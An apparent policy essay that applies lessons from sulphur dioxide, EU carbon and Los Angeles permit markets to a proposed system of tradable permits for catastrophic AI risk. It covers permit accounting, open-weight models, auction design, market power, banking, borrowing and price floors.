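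An update can also lower risk, as Anthropic's new filter was meant to do. The filter took less than three weeks to train and deploy. Under a permit system, an assessor would estimate how much risk it removed, and Anthropic could weigh the permits saved against the annoyance to customers whose harmless requests the filter blocked. If the jailbreak gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from other models, the filter would save almost no permits.

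Assessors get their best evidence while a model is in use, because they can study what users do. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days so it can investigate attempts to get past the safeguards. A monthly duty is also enforceable when the developer runs the model on computers it controls. Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. on June 12 and announced the same day that it was removing access for all users. A company that ran out of permits could likewise remove access, although it could not take back answers that people had already copied.

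The simplest arrangement is therefore for each developer to have a single account and surrender permits every month for everything it does. Ball and Ramakrishnan similarly argue that frontier AI law should apply to large developers instead of individual models, for example to companies that spend more than a certain amount on AI research each year. With one account, nobody would have to decide whether Fable and Mythos are one model or two. The permits would cover both the danger of running existing models and the danger of building stronger ones, which are separate in Gan's model.

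Monthly billing alone would let a developer start something it could not afford to continue, so B should also have to hold enough permits to cover the forecast risk before it starts training or releases a model. It would surrender them as the risk arose and could sell any it didn't need. The training run and the release would be checkpoints that added nothing to the bill. This is more demanding than a release right because assessors would have to follow a company's work all year, but a system that covered only releases would miss most of the risk in the example.

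### Open weights

The monthly account stops working when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download the model, run it privately and fine-tune away its safeguards. Developers lose control once they publish the weights, as Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. The developer can stop offering the model, but that no longer reduces the risk, and the regulator cannot bill thousands of unknown users.

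The regulator would therefore have to collect permits for all the future risk before publication. Suppose an open-weight model will impose 50 units of risk a year for ten years. B would have to buy 500 permits, which would cost $7.5 billion at the running example's price. If the risk instead halves every year as people improve their defences, B would need about 100 permits, costing $1.5 billion. The risk might also grow for a while as people build better tools around the model. Nobody can know at publication which forecast is right, and if the one used to set the number of permits proves too low, later payments won't make the model safer.

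Publishing a model's weights also uses up part of the ceiling in future years. Six models that each add 50 units of risk every year would fill the annual ceiling of 300, leaving no room to run or train anything else. A regulator could limit the share of future permits that open-weight models may use, or require a wide safety margin in the forecast. Developers who later add dangerous capabilities to a published model should owe permits for what they add, but the original developer should owe permits for changes that are easy and predictable, such as removing safeguards. If both owed permits for the same change, the risk would be counted twice.

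American law may make such a charge difficult. Handing over weights fits the legal concept of an export better than answering a customer's questions does, but export rules exempt software that is already widely available. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) concludes that Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government little room to regulate open-weight models. It is also unclear whether weights count as speech. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system in case they do. The White House largely left open-source developers, who have the most at stake, out of the preview of its framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

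A charge on publication could also discourage a kind of openness that makes development safer. In Gan's model, if every company published its AI capabilities research at once, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by a common rule. Gan admits that real releases fall short because they come late, leave out some research and help foreign rivals. Still, publishing research findings differs from releasing a finished model that anyone can run, and a permit system should assess the two separately.

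## US sulphur dioxide allowances: auctions and saving permits

Once a law defines what a permit covers, the government has to decide how developers get permits and whether they may save unused ones. The American market in allowances for sulphur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain, offers more than thirty years of experience with both. Congress created it in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 to cut annual emissions by 10 million tons from their 1980 level.

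### Free permits that never expire

Each permit, which the law calls an allowance, covers one ton of sulphur dioxide. From 1995 the 263 dirtiest generating units needed allowances, and from 2000 about 3,200 units did, under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year. The government gave nearly all the allowances to existing power stations for free. At the end of each year, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) compared each station's allowances with the readings from its chimney monitors and fined the station $2,000 for every ton its allowances didn't cover.

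Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996), in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*, explain that each allowance is assigned a year and can be used in that year or any later one, but not earlier. Power companies could save as many allowances as they liked but could not borrow from future years. They saved heavily from the start. Figures in Montero and Ellerman (1998), in *Explaining low sulfur dioxide allowance prices*, imply that about 3.4 million of the 8.7 million allowances available for 1995 went unused that year.

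Power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the stations generated 25% more electricity from coal (Schmalensee and Stavins, *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, 2012). Estimates of how much money trading saved, compared with requiring companies to use particular methods, range from 15% to 90%, depending on the requirements assumed. Emissions reached the target of 8.95 million tons in 2007. By 2022 they had fallen to 852,000 tons (EPA, *2022 Progress Report At A Glance*, 2024), though several other rules also applied by then.

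### From cheap allowances to worthless ones

Before trading began, analysts expected allowances to cost $250 to $350 in the first phase and $500 to $700 in the second. The first auction, in 1993, cleared at $131, and by early 1996 the price was below $70. Montero and Ellerman compare an industry forecast of $273 with the actual average of $105 in 1995 and 1996. They attribute 60% of the gap to low-sulphur coal from Wyoming, which had become cheap in the Midwest after the government deregulated the railways, and another 27% to investments that companies could not undo. Companies that expected expensive allowances had built scrubbers, which remove sulphur from chimney gas. Once they had paid for the scrubbers, they kept running them, which lowered the price further.

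AI developers could make the same mistake. Suppose A, B and C all expect permits to cost $30 million each and make permanent safety investments on that basis. Under the running example's invented cost figures, they would cut 500 units when the ceiling required only 300, and spend $6.5 billion instead of $2.25 billion. The public would be safer than the law required, but 200 permits would have no use except as savings.

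The allowances later lost almost all their value because the government changed the rules. Medical research had shown that fine particles formed from sulphur dioxide were killing people. Schmalensee and Stavins estimated the programme's benefits at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, nearly all from better health, and its costs at $2 billion at most. This was a strong case for tightening the cap, but the 1990 law gave the EPA no power to change it.

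In 2005 the Bush administration instead issued a rule that would have made power stations in many eastern states surrender three allowances per ton instead of one. The price rose above $1,200 that year because saved allowances would count under the new rule, and hurricanes and damaged railway lines pushed it higher. It then fell as states and power companies challenged the rule. On July 11, 2008, a federal appeals court struck the rule down because it did not account for which states' pollution reached which others. The price dropped from $315 to $115 in a day. A replacement rule set separate limits for each state and left the national allowances with hardly any use. In the 2012 auction they sold for 56 cents each. EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* records a single bidder, who bought all 125,000 allowances in the main sale for a total of $1,250.

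If developer B had saved 100 risk permits worth $15 million each, a price fall like the one in July 2008 would cut their value from $1.5 billion to about $550 million. Developers who fear this have less reason to reduce risk early. A law could reassure them by stating in advance what will happen to saved permits under a new ceiling. The north-eastern states used a fairly gentle method in their carbon market, letting companies keep their saved allowances but lowering later caps to reduce the total. At the end of 2020, companies there held 95.5 million unused allowances, almost as many as the cap for the whole year. According to Potomac Economics (2025), which monitors the market, the states subtracted that surplus from the caps for 2021 to 2025.

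### A flaw in the auctions

Congress added auctions to the sulphur programme because new power producers feared that established companies would hoard allowances. The EPA holds back 2.8% of the allowances, auctions them every year and returns the money to the power companies. Each winner pays its own bid (pay-as-bid). Joskow and colleagues trace this rule to congressional staff acting for Midwestern states, which expected to sell allowances and wanted high prices. Schmalensee, who worked on the policy for the administration, spent hours trying to persuade the staff that buyers would bid less than they were willing to pay, but they accused him of not understanding basic economics.

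Economists worried most that the auction encouraged sellers to ask for less than their allowances were worth. Private owners may offer allowances in the same auction as the EPA. After selling its own, the EPA matches the lowest asking price with the highest remaining bid, and the seller receives the amount bid. An owner whose allowance is worth $100 might therefore ask for only $60 in order to be matched earlier with a higher bid, perhaps $150. The owner would lose $30, however, if the only remaining bid were $70.

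*An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives in the EPA's Emission Trading* (Cason 1995) tested this incentive with the roles reversed, so that the highest bidder won but paid a randomly drawn asking price. If values and asking prices are spread evenly over a range, the best bid with N bidders is 2N/(N + 1) times what the item is worth to the bidder. That is 50% above its value with three bidders and 71% above with six, so more competition pushes bids further from true values. Laboratory subjects bid even higher than this against each other, but not against computerised opponents that followed the formula. *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism* reports twelve laboratory markets. In these, a uniform-price auction, where every winner pays the same price, was more efficient than the EPA's format and gave more accurate prices.

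The flaw did little damage to the real market in its early years, because hardly anyone had to use the auction. Joskow and colleagues found that by March 1996 companies had traded about 6.7 million allowances privately and fewer than 0.8 million at auction, and that auction prices matched brokers' quotes. EPA's *1996 SO2 Allowance Auction* lists only 8,000 privately offered allowances in the main sale, alongside the agency's own 150,000. But Xia (2025) concludes in *Discriminatory auctions lead to lower allowance prices* that pay-as-bid lowered prices and that market concentration made the auction work worse. Joskow and colleagues accept that the design could matter more if auctions were the only place to trade. A market with three AI developers would be close to that, since it would have few private trades to correct a bad auction price.

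### Giving permits to three developers

Free allocation is the easiest method to get through a legislature. Power companies would have fought an auction of all the allowances, and the government could distribute free ones to win the most votes. Joskow and Schmalensee's *The Political Economy of Market-Based Environmental Policy* finds clear signs that lobbying influenced who received them. In Montgomery's competitive market, the initial allocation affects only how wealth is distributed.

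*Market Power and Transferable Property Rights* (Hahn 1982, published in 1984) shows that this is no longer true when one company is large enough to move the price. In the model, a large company trades with many small ones that take the price as given. If it has more permits than it would use in a competitive market, it sells too few, to keep the price up. If it has fewer, it buys too few, to keep the price down. The market reaches the cheapest division of cuts only if the large company starts with exactly the number of permits it would end up using.

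Developer A is in the first position if each developer receives 100 permits. When A sells x permits, B and C will pay 20 − 0.1x million dollars for each, and A's next cut costs 10 + 0.1x million. Selling one more permit lowers the price of all the others, so A's extra revenue is only 20 − 0.2x million. A therefore stops at about 33 permits instead of 50, and the price is $16.7 million instead of $15 million. A gains $42 million, and the total cost of abatement rises by $28 million.

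If B receives all 300 permits, it keeps 160, although total abatement would cost least if it kept 125. Abatement then costs $163 million more than that minimum. A regulator could prevent this by giving each developer the number of permits it would use in a competitive market, but the regulator would need to know every developer's costs.

If the regulator gave more free permits to developers with a higher past risk, developers would have a reason to stay dangerous until the law took effect. The sulphur programme had a related problem because it let other power stations join early and based their allowances on old emissions. Stations whose emissions had already fallen gained the most from joining, and in 1995 they received about 247,000 surplus allowances, according to Montero and Ellerman. A small AI company that had just retired its riskiest model could profit in the same way.

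### Auctioning permits to three developers

An auction avoids the argument over past risk. In a uniform-price auction, each developer states how many permits it would buy at each price, and everyone pays the price at which demand equals supply. If all three developers bid honestly, the 300 permits in the example sell for $15 million each. But *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets* (Montero, 2009) explains that a large bidder can lower the price by asking for fewer permits. If A and C bid honestly, B does best by buying 100 permits instead of 125. This lowers the price to $13.3 million and saves B $104 million, net of its extra abatement costs.

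| How developers get permits | Price | A's risk | B's risk | C's risk | Total abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any method, if nobody can influence the price | $15.0m | 50 | 125 | 125 | $2,250m |
| 100 free permits each, A holds some back | $16.7m | 67 | 117 | 117 | $2,278m |
| All permits free to B, B holds some back | $17.3m | 27 | 160 | 113 | $2,413m |
| Uniform-price auction, B asks for too few | $13.3m | 67 | 100 | 133 | $2,333m |

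The total risk is 300 units in every row, apart from rounding, so this kind of market power wastes money without breaking the ceiling.

A pay-as-bid auction would not remove the problem. If B bid what each permit is worth to it, from $40 million for the first to $15 million for the last, it would pay $3.4 billion for 125 permits, compared with $1.9 billion at a uniform price. B would therefore try to guess the lowest winning bid and offer slightly more. With three bidders and few past sales to learn from, a developer could easily guess wrong and go without permits it needed.

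Montero proposes a uniform-price auction with rebates, in which each company pays what its permits would have been worth to the others. If B took no permits, A and C would share all 300, and an extra one would be worth only $6.7 million to them. As B takes more, that value rises to $15 million. B's 125 permits would therefore cost it $1.35 billion, after a rebate of about $520 million on the uniform price. B would gain nothing by understating its demand, because the payment for any given number of permits depends only on the others' bids. Montero simulated this auction for two sewage works and three pulp and paper mills on a Chilean river. The pollution cuts cost $3.8 million a year, compared with $11.7 million under a uniform standard.

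Of these methods, the rebate auction looks best suited to a handful of developers, though a politician might struggle to defend a $520 million rebate to a large AI company. With so few bidders, they might also collude. *Auction Design for Selling CO2 Emission*, an interim study for the north-eastern states, recommended raising the price in open rounds and finishing with a sealed round, which makes it harder for bidders to coordinate.

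### Buying permits to keep rivals out

Economists have extended Hahn's model to cover companies that buy extra permits to hurt their rivals. Montero doubts that this motive has a visible effect on ordinary permit trading, and in his numerical example other factors cancel out its effect. But AI companies competing for a large prize may care far more about excluding a rival than power companies do.

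In the example, no permit is worth more than $40 million to A or C. B could bid slightly more than that for all 300 and leave them with none. This would cost $12 billion, over six times what B would spend in an honest auction. The assessed risk would fall to 200 units, since B has no use for more, but B would be the only developer left. The rebate auction would make exclusion cheaper, because B would pay only for A's and C's losses, about $5.7 billion, and not for what customers lose by having a single supplier.

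The straightforward remedy is a limit on holdings. If no developer could hold more than 150 permits, the cheapest division of 50, 125 and 125 would still be possible, and rivals could always get at least 150 between them. The sulphur auctions have no such limit. The EPA accepts bids of any size from anyone, including environmental groups that might buy allowances and never use them (EPA 2026). Joskow and colleagues note that some buyers bid through intermediaries or under special trading names to keep their identities confidential. An AI regulator would have to know who was really buying, or a developer could get round the limit by buying through a friendly investor.

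Four companies received 43% of the sulphur allowances for 1995 to 1999, yet the studies that Montero reviews found no sign of market power. This is only mildly reassuring for AI, because the four traded with many other power companies and became heavy buyers after 2000. A large buyer has little power over the price of permits that others can save, because if it tries to hold the price down, sellers wait, knowing that it will have to buy more later. A large seller is more dangerous. In Montero's example, a company that starts with the entire stock of saved permits raises the initial price by 55% and total costs by 28%.

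### Saving risk for later

Suppose the three AI developers together use 200 permits in the first year, save 100 and use 400 in the second. The total hazard over the two years is 0.002 + 0.004 = 0.006, the same as if they had used 300 permits each year, so the chance of a catastrophe within two years is 0.598% either way. The public gains slightly from the saving, since any catastrophe is likely to come later. But the risk in the second year is about 0.4%, although the law was meant to keep it to at most 0.3%.

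If the legislature mainly wants to limit the total chance over many years, this is harmless as long as the estimates are equally good in both years. But the second year's estimates may be worse, because the saved permits come from models that assessors have studied, and developers may use them for stronger models that nobody understands as well. Suppose the first year's estimates are right but the true risk in the second year is twice the assessed risk. The true total is then 300 + 600 = 900 units without saving and 200 + 800 = 1,000 with it.

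The regulator could require two saved permits for each unit of risk in a later year. This discount makes sense as a precaution if assessors suspect that they will understate the danger of new models but can't say by how much. If they knew that their estimates would be half the true risk, they should correct the estimates instead.

Developers would probably save many of their permits. If they saved the same share as the power companies did in 1995, about 117 of the first year's 300 permits would be left, allowing up to 417 units in the second year. Olson, Hoffman and Houser found that participants in laboratory permit markets saved more when they faced more uncertainty, and AI developers face a lot of it. Developers would also want to use their saved permits when their most powerful models arrived, and in Gan's scenario nearly all the danger comes then.

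A limit on withdrawals deals with this fairly simply. The regulator could issue 250 permits a year and let developers use up to 50 saved ones in total. No year could then exceed 300 units, and developers would still have a reason to cut risk early. However, the ceiling would be somewhat tighter, at 250 units, in years when developers use no saved permits.

### Borrowing from next year

With borrowing, the developers might use 400 permits this year and 200 next year, and the two-year hazard would again be 0.006. Kling and Rubin (1997), in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution*, showed that companies allowed to save and borrow permits one for one will often pollute too much early and too little later. Companies prefer to delay the cost of cutting pollution because money spent later is worth less today, but early pollution does no less damage than later pollution. Kling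 and Rubin proposed changing the exchange rate between years so that companies repay borrowed permits with interest.

The size of the effect is easy to work out in the running example. Let d be what a dollar of next year's permit costs is worth to a developer today. If the three use e units this year and 600 − e next year, this year's price is (600 − e)/20 million dollars and next year's is e/20. They borrow until this year's price is d times next year's, which gives

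e = 600/(1 + d).

At an interest rate of 5%, d is 0.952 and e is about 307, so they borrow 7 units. If they had to repay 1.05 permits for each one borrowed, they would borrow none.

Risk permits give developers further reasons to discount the future. A catastrophe this year might destroy the borrower or the regulator, and then nobody would repay the debt, but at 300 units a year the chance of a catastrophe is only 0.3%. The table shows how much the developers would borrow if each reason applied on its own. The chances of bankruptcy and of the law becoming irrelevant are invented.

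| Why next year's permits seem cheaper | d | Units borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% chance that a catastrophe cancels the debt | 0.997 | 0.5 |
| 5% interest rate | 0.952 | 7 |
| 5% chance that the borrower goes bankrupt | 0.95 | 8 |
| 50% chance that the permit law no longer matters | 0.5 | 100 |

The cancelled debt would matter if the ceiling were much looser. If three companies each ran at the AI Futures Project's limit of 1% a month, there would be a 30% chance of a catastrophe cancelling a debt due in a year.

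The regulator can partly contain the problem of a borrower going bankrupt. Suppose B owes 100 permits and closes. The regulator can issue 200 permits next year instead of 300, and A and C will pay about $13.3 million for each, down from $15 million, because B no longer needs any. This doesn't work if another company buys B's models and keeps running them without taking on the debt. The regulator could also demand security, as the EPA does when it makes bidders pay in advance or provide a bank's guarantee. But a deposit of $1.5 billion, enough for 100 borrowed permits at $15 million each, would cover only half the debt if the price doubled.

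Pressure to forgive the debts would be harder to resist if everyone had borrowed. If A, B and C each borrowed 100 permits, they could avoid making any cuts in the first year but would have no permits left for the second. They would then have to switch off every model or remove all the risk. Few governments would enforce that against the whole industry, and developers who expected forgiveness would borrow more.

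The last row of the table is the strongest reason to forbid borrowing. A developer that expects AI to advance as fast as in the AI Futures Project's worked example may think that when its debt falls due, it will be rich enough to ignore the cost, too important to punish, or no longer in control of its systems. It would borrow most when its models were advancing fastest, which is also when extra risk is hardest to assess.

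The sulphur market offers a safer way to plan ahead. Every year the EPA sells some allowances that nobody can use for another seven years. An AI regulator could also sell permits for the next two or three years in advance. Developers could then buy future permits without adding to this year's risk.

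## The European carbon market of 2005–2007: a cap set too high

Early sulphur allowances were cheap mainly because cutting pollution cost less than the industry expected. The price in the European Union's carbon market fell almost to zero because governments had issued more allowances than companies needed. That market, the EU Emissions Trading System, opened in January 2005 with a three-year trial, Phase I, covering more than 10,000 power stations and factories. Each allowance let its holder emit one tonne of carbon dioxide. Governments set the total, about 2.1 billion allowances a year, before they had reliable figures for what the plants emitted.

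### Setting a cap without measurements

Each country wrote its own plan for how many allowances to issue and to whom. *The European Carbon Market in Action* (Convery, Ellerman and De Perthuis, 2008) describes a rushed process. The law took effect in October 2003, and plans were due by the end of March 2004. Governments had national statistics on energy use but no emissions records for individual plants, so they asked the companies for this data.

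Ellerman and Buchner (2006) explain in *Over-Allocation or Abatement?* that a plant's free allowances would depend on the emissions figures its owner submitted, so owners had a reason to choose higher figures wherever there was doubt. Officials cross-checked the figures where they could, and competitors would have objected to wild claims, but by 2006 nobody had measured how much exaggeration went uncorrected.

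Governments then forecast what the plants would emit in 2005–2007 without a carbon market, and set their caps close to the forecast. They tried to give factories all the allowances they needed and left power stations, which face little foreign competition, to absorb any shortage. Convery and colleagues point out that forecasting errors do more damage when the intended cut is small. If the regulator in the running example expected 600 units of risk and set the ceiling at 570, a forecast about 5% too high would leave the developers with nothing to cut. With a ceiling of 300, the forecast would have to be twice the true figure to have the same effect.

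Governments also had reasons to be generous with allowances. Friends of the Earth Europe's *EU member states abuse emissions trading system* accused them of giving in to pressure from polluting industries. The European Commission, which had to approve the national allocation plans, cut 290 million allowances from them over the three years. It cut some proposals for the next phase much more deeply, including Estonia's by 47.8%, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts decision on Estonia’s national allocation plan for 2008-2012* (2007). Asking for too many allowances in the Commission's view doesn't prove that a government was dishonest. Eight eastern European governments challenged the Commission's decisions, arguing that its forecasting model overlooked their circumstances.

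### Four days in April

Allowances traded at around €7 in early 2005 and about €30 by April 2006. Power companies were buying what they needed, while many companies with spare allowances weren't selling. On April 21, a trade newsletter ran an editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low".

Four days later, the Netherlands and the Czech Republic announced that their plants had emitted 7% and 15% less in 2005 than their allowances permitted. The price fell by about 10%. France and part of Belgium then reported surpluses too, and Spain reported a smaller shortage than traders had expected. By Friday, April 28, an allowance cost €13.35, down from €29.20 on Monday. The Commission published the full figures on May 15. The table shows Ellerman and Buchner's updated totals, with some of the largest surpluses and shortages.

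| | Allowances for 2005 (millions) | Verified emissions (million tonnes) | Surplus or shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 countries together | 2,087.9 | 2,006.6 | +3.9% |
| Germany | 495.0 | 474.0 | +4.2% |
| Poland | 235.6 | 205.4 | +12.8% |
| Lithuania | 13.5 | 6.6 | +51.1% |
| Italy | 215.8 | 225.3 | −4.4% |
| United Kingdom | 206.0 | 242.5 | −17.7% |

Traders had known the number of allowances since mid-2005. What surprised them was how little the plants had emitted.

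The price stayed near €15 over the summer, but the surplus persisted, totalling 118 million allowances over 2005 and 2006. Companies could not carry Phase I allowances into the next phase, which began in 2008, so any left over at the end of 2007 would be worthless. The price fell below €1 in February 2007 and ended the year at €0.02. Meanwhile, allowances for 2008–2012 rose to as much as €25, so a company that could choose when to cut emissions had a strong reason to wait until 2008.

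Convery and colleagues argue that letting companies save their allowances for the next phase would have kept the price from falling to zero. But it would have carried the surplus into that phase and loosened its cap.

### How much of the surplus was real abatement?

A surplus can arise because a government issued too many allowances or because companies cut their emissions. Ellerman and Buchner use the term over-allocation only for allowances beyond what plants would have emitted without the market. This amount can only be estimated, since what would have happened "is not observed and never will be".

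They looked for likely cases of over-allocation by dividing each country's net surplus by the total spare allowances at its plants with a surplus. Lithuania scores 1.0 because almost none of its plants were short of allowances. Germany scores about 0.45 because many of its plants needed extra allowances. Countries above 0.6 received 29% of all allowances and had a combined surplus of about 100 million. On this test, over-allocation could explain a surplus of roughly that size at most.

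Ellerman and Buchner estimated how much the market had cut emissions, starting from what companies had reported for the years around 2002. Because the European economy had since grown and was using carbon only slightly more efficiently, emissions would probably have risen by 1% to 2% a year without the market, to between 2.14 and 2.21 billion tonnes in 2005. Actual emissions were 2.01 billion, which implies a cut of 130 to 200 million tonnes. However, if western companies had exaggerated their earlier emissions by about 5% and eastern ones by about 12%, the estimated cut would disappear. Ellerman and Buchner considered that much exaggeration unlikely and concluded that the cut was probably between 50 and 200 million tonnes. With data for 2006, they narrowed the range to between 50 and 100 million tonnes a year.

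Anderson, Di Maria and Convery (2009), in *Abatement and Allocation in the Pilot Phase of the EU ETS*, reached a gloomier conclusion using a statistical model of past industrial emissions. They estimated that over the three years there was an over-allocation of 376 million allowances and abatement of 107 million tonnes. They also found that some plants emitted 119 million tonnes more than they would have without the market, perhaps partly because owners thought high emissions would earn them more allowances later. On these figures, the market slightly raised emissions. Anderson and Di Maria revised the estimates in a 2011 paper of the same title, and still found both over-allocation and abatement.

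Companies probably made some real cuts while allowances cost €20 to €30. Umweltbundesamt's *Despite rise in German industry’s emissions in 2007* reports that German plants emitted slightly less on average in 2005–2007 than in 2000–2004 despite strong economic growth, and that their emissions rose by 2% in 2007, when allowances were almost free. It is less clear whether the cuts outweighed the extra emissions elsewhere.

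### A tighter cap, and then another surplus

A Commission official said the first verified figures gave it "a much better fact-based platform", according to IEMA's *Commission reassures on carbon price crash* (2006). For 2008–2012, the Commission used one forecasting model for every country and largely set the national totals itself. Mondo Visione (2009) reported that the Commission secured a 6.5% reduction in allowances and that emissions fell by 3% in 2008. From 2013, the EU replaced the national plans with central rules and auctioned far more of the allowances.

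These repairs did not prevent another surplus. An economic downturn cut emissions, and companies also used about 1.1 billion credits from projects abroad. They carried 1.75 billion unused allowances into 2013. The Commission knew from verified data what plants had emitted in 2005, but not what they would emit in a recession.

The EU therefore agreed in 2015 to create a market stability reserve, which adjusts the supply of allowances automatically. At the time, the price was well below €10, according to Budín (2026), in *EU ETS allowance surplus falls, but over 190 million to be withdrawn*. Each year, the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, meaning those that companies have received but not yet needed. The rules then depend on that number:

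| Allowances in circulation | What happens over the next 12 months |
|---|---|
| Above 1,096 million | The reserve takes 24% of that number out of future auctions |
| 833 to 1,096 million | The reserve takes the excess over 833 million |
| 400 to 833 million | Nothing |
| Below 400 million | The reserve releases 100 million for auction |

The reserve began operating in 2019. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled any allowances in it above 400 million, for a total of more than 3 billion so far. According to the European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026), companies held 1,148 million allowances at the end of 2024 and 1,023 million at the end of 2025, so the reserve will take in 190 million between September 2026 and August 2027. Sandbag's *EU ETS review impact on the market balance* (2026) uses a wider count, which includes the reserve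 itself and allowances set aside for new plants. By that measure, the surplus is still 1.9 billion, or 1.7 times the emissions the market covered in 2025.

The repairs have worked fairly well. Christoph estimates that covered emissions have fallen by roughly 47% since the market began, though other energy and climate policies also contributed.

Politicians can still weaken an automatic rule when it becomes inconvenient. In April 2026, when energy prices were high, the Commission proposed to stop cancelling allowances. In October, the member states and the European Parliament agreed to keep cancelling them, but only those above 700 million, as The Brussels Times reported in *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the change in November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in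 the ETS reserve*. That month, a leaked compromise on wider reforms included concessions on free allowances and foreign credits. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) describes environmental groups' objections.

### A ceiling of 300 when the assessors find 280

Suppose the three AI developers' 600 units of unabated risk were only a forecast, and the assessors put the figure at 280 in the first year. The developers need 280 permits and the regulator has issued 300. On the example's invented cost figures, the permit price in millions of dollars is

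p = (U − 300)/20

where U is the assessed risk without any abatement. The price is $15 million when U is 600 and $5 million when U is 400. At 280 the formula gives a negative number, so the price is zero and the market rewards no safety work at all.

A revision of this size could happen even if nobody's opinion changed. Switching from the mean to the median of the AI researchers' estimates described earlier would reduce 600 units to about 185.

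How bad this is depends on why the figure fell. If the forecasters were too pessimistic and the true risk is 280 units, the country is within the limit it chose. The zero price is still wasteful, because the cheapest units cost almost nothing to remove and each does $15 million of expected harm. But if the forecast was right and the assessors are too lenient, the true risk is 600 units, twice the limit, and nothing in the market distinguishes this case from the first.

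AI developers would have reason to encourage an overestimate of their risk before the regulator set the ceiling, particularly if the forecast determined their free permits, and an underestimate afterwards. European companies could exaggerate only their forecasts, because independent verifiers checked what each plant went on to emit. An AI developer that forecast 200 units and later received a rating of 93 could credit the difference to its safety research.

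One protection is to base the ceiling on how much risk the public will accept rather than on a forecast of what developers would do without a law. An exaggerated forecast would then give developers no extra permits. The AI Futures Project's monthly limit lacks this protection because it depends on an assumed risk at full speed. A ceiling based on public tolerance would still depend on honest assessments of risk afterwards.

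### Why no verified figure will arrive

Europe's first cap was a guess, but within 16 months regulators could compare it with verified emissions. Economists largely agreed on actual emissions, though they still disagreed about how much companies would have emitted without the market. In a market for catastrophic AI risk, both the actual risk and the risk without the market would be estimates.

Years without a catastrophe would do little to correct them, as the earlier example of a tenfold error showed. Someone who initially thought 280 and 600 units equally likely would need about 720 such years before the odds reached ten to one in favour of the lower figure. A catastrophe would make the higher figure only about twice as likely as the lower one, because it could happen under either.

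Assessors can check part of an estimate by counting incidents. Suppose they expect three serious containment failures a year and think each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to catastrophe, for a total of 300 units. If six failures occur, they should probably raise their estimate, though six or more would occur in about 8% of years even if the true average were three. A regulator should require these incident counts, which are the nearest equivalent to Europe's emissions reports. But the 1 in 1,000 figure would remain a judgement, and it could be wrong by much more than the expected number of incidents.

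### Keeping the price above zero

The simplest remedy is a price floor, a minimum price at which the regulator will sell permits. With a floor of $5 million, A would cut 50 units and B and C 25 each, leaving an assessed risk of 180. This would cost $250 million and, if the assessors are right, prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm. If they have understated every source of risk by the same proportion and the true total is 600, the same cuts would reduce it to about 386, which is a large improvement but still above the ceiling. The floor would not help with a danger that the assessors had missed completely, because reducing that danger would not lower the number of permits developers need.

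A floor also requires someone to put a price on risk, which the cap was supposed to avoid. But the price need not be exactly right. In the example, any floor up to $15 million would be better than zero.

Lowering the cap automatically avoids the need to choose a price, but a rule copied from Europe would be far too slow. The European reserve removes no allowances until companies hold 833 million spare ones, about 73% of a year's emissions. For three developers with 280 units, the equivalent would be about 205 spare permits, which would take more than ten years to save at 20 a year. The European reserve also releases allowances when few are in circulation, so a copy could let developers take more risk just after their ratings had risen.

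A faster rule might set each year's ceiling at 90% of the previous year's assessed risk. The second year's ceiling would be 252 units, and the price would rise to $1.4 million. If the assessors stayed equally lenient, a true risk that began at 600 units would take seven years to fall below 300. But every unit that a developer removed would lower the next year's ceiling, so developers might put off cheap safety work to keep the ceiling high, much as some European plants may have kept up their emissions to earn future allowances.

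A schedule fixed in advance doesn't have this problem. If the ceiling fell by 5% a year regardless of the ratings, it would be 271 units in the third year and would start to require cuts, except where developers could use saved permits instead. A fixed schedule would work well with a price floor, which would reward safety work in the first two years.

Shorter compliance periods would expose a bad forecast sooner. With quarterly assessments, the regulator would learn after three months if the developers needed fewer permits than it had expected, and could issue fewer for the next quarter. The regulator should publish all the ratings at the same time. In Europe, news came out country by country over several days. In a market with three developers, anyone who saw one rating early could trade on it.

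But if permits expired every quarter, any surplus would send the price to zero by the end of the quarter, as in 2007. Developers would also have little reason to start safety projects that took longer than three months. It would be better to review the ceiling often and let permits last longer. Suppose the ceiling stays at 300 units, and the developers, rated at 280 this year, expect 600 next year because stronger models are coming. The table shows what happens under different rules for saving permits, ignoring interest.

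| Rule for unused permits | Price this year | Risk this year | Price next year | Risk next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They expire | $0 | 280 | $15m | 300 |
| Developers may save up to 50 | $1.5m | 250 | $12.5m | 350 |
| Developers may save any number | $7m | 140 | $7m | 460 |

Unlimited saving rewards current safety work most, but it allows 460 units in the year when the new models arrive. If this year's rating of 280 is too low, some of the saved permits come from the assessors' mistake, and developers would use them to run more dangerous systems. A saving limit of 50 keeps next year's risk closer to the ceiling, but a price of $1.5 million is a weak incentive, so the regulator would still need the price floor.

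## California and the north-eastern US states: price ceilings and reserves

In 2000 permits in Los Angeles became too expensive, the opposite of Europe's problem. Since 1994 the Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) had limited smog-causing nitrogen oxides from several hundred industrial plants. Permits were plentiful in the early years, so many companies put off installing pollution controls. They couldn't save spare permits, because each was valid for only one year. Then California ran short of electricity, and gas-fired power stations around Los Angeles ran far more than usual. They all needed extra permits at once, and the price rose roughly tenfold.

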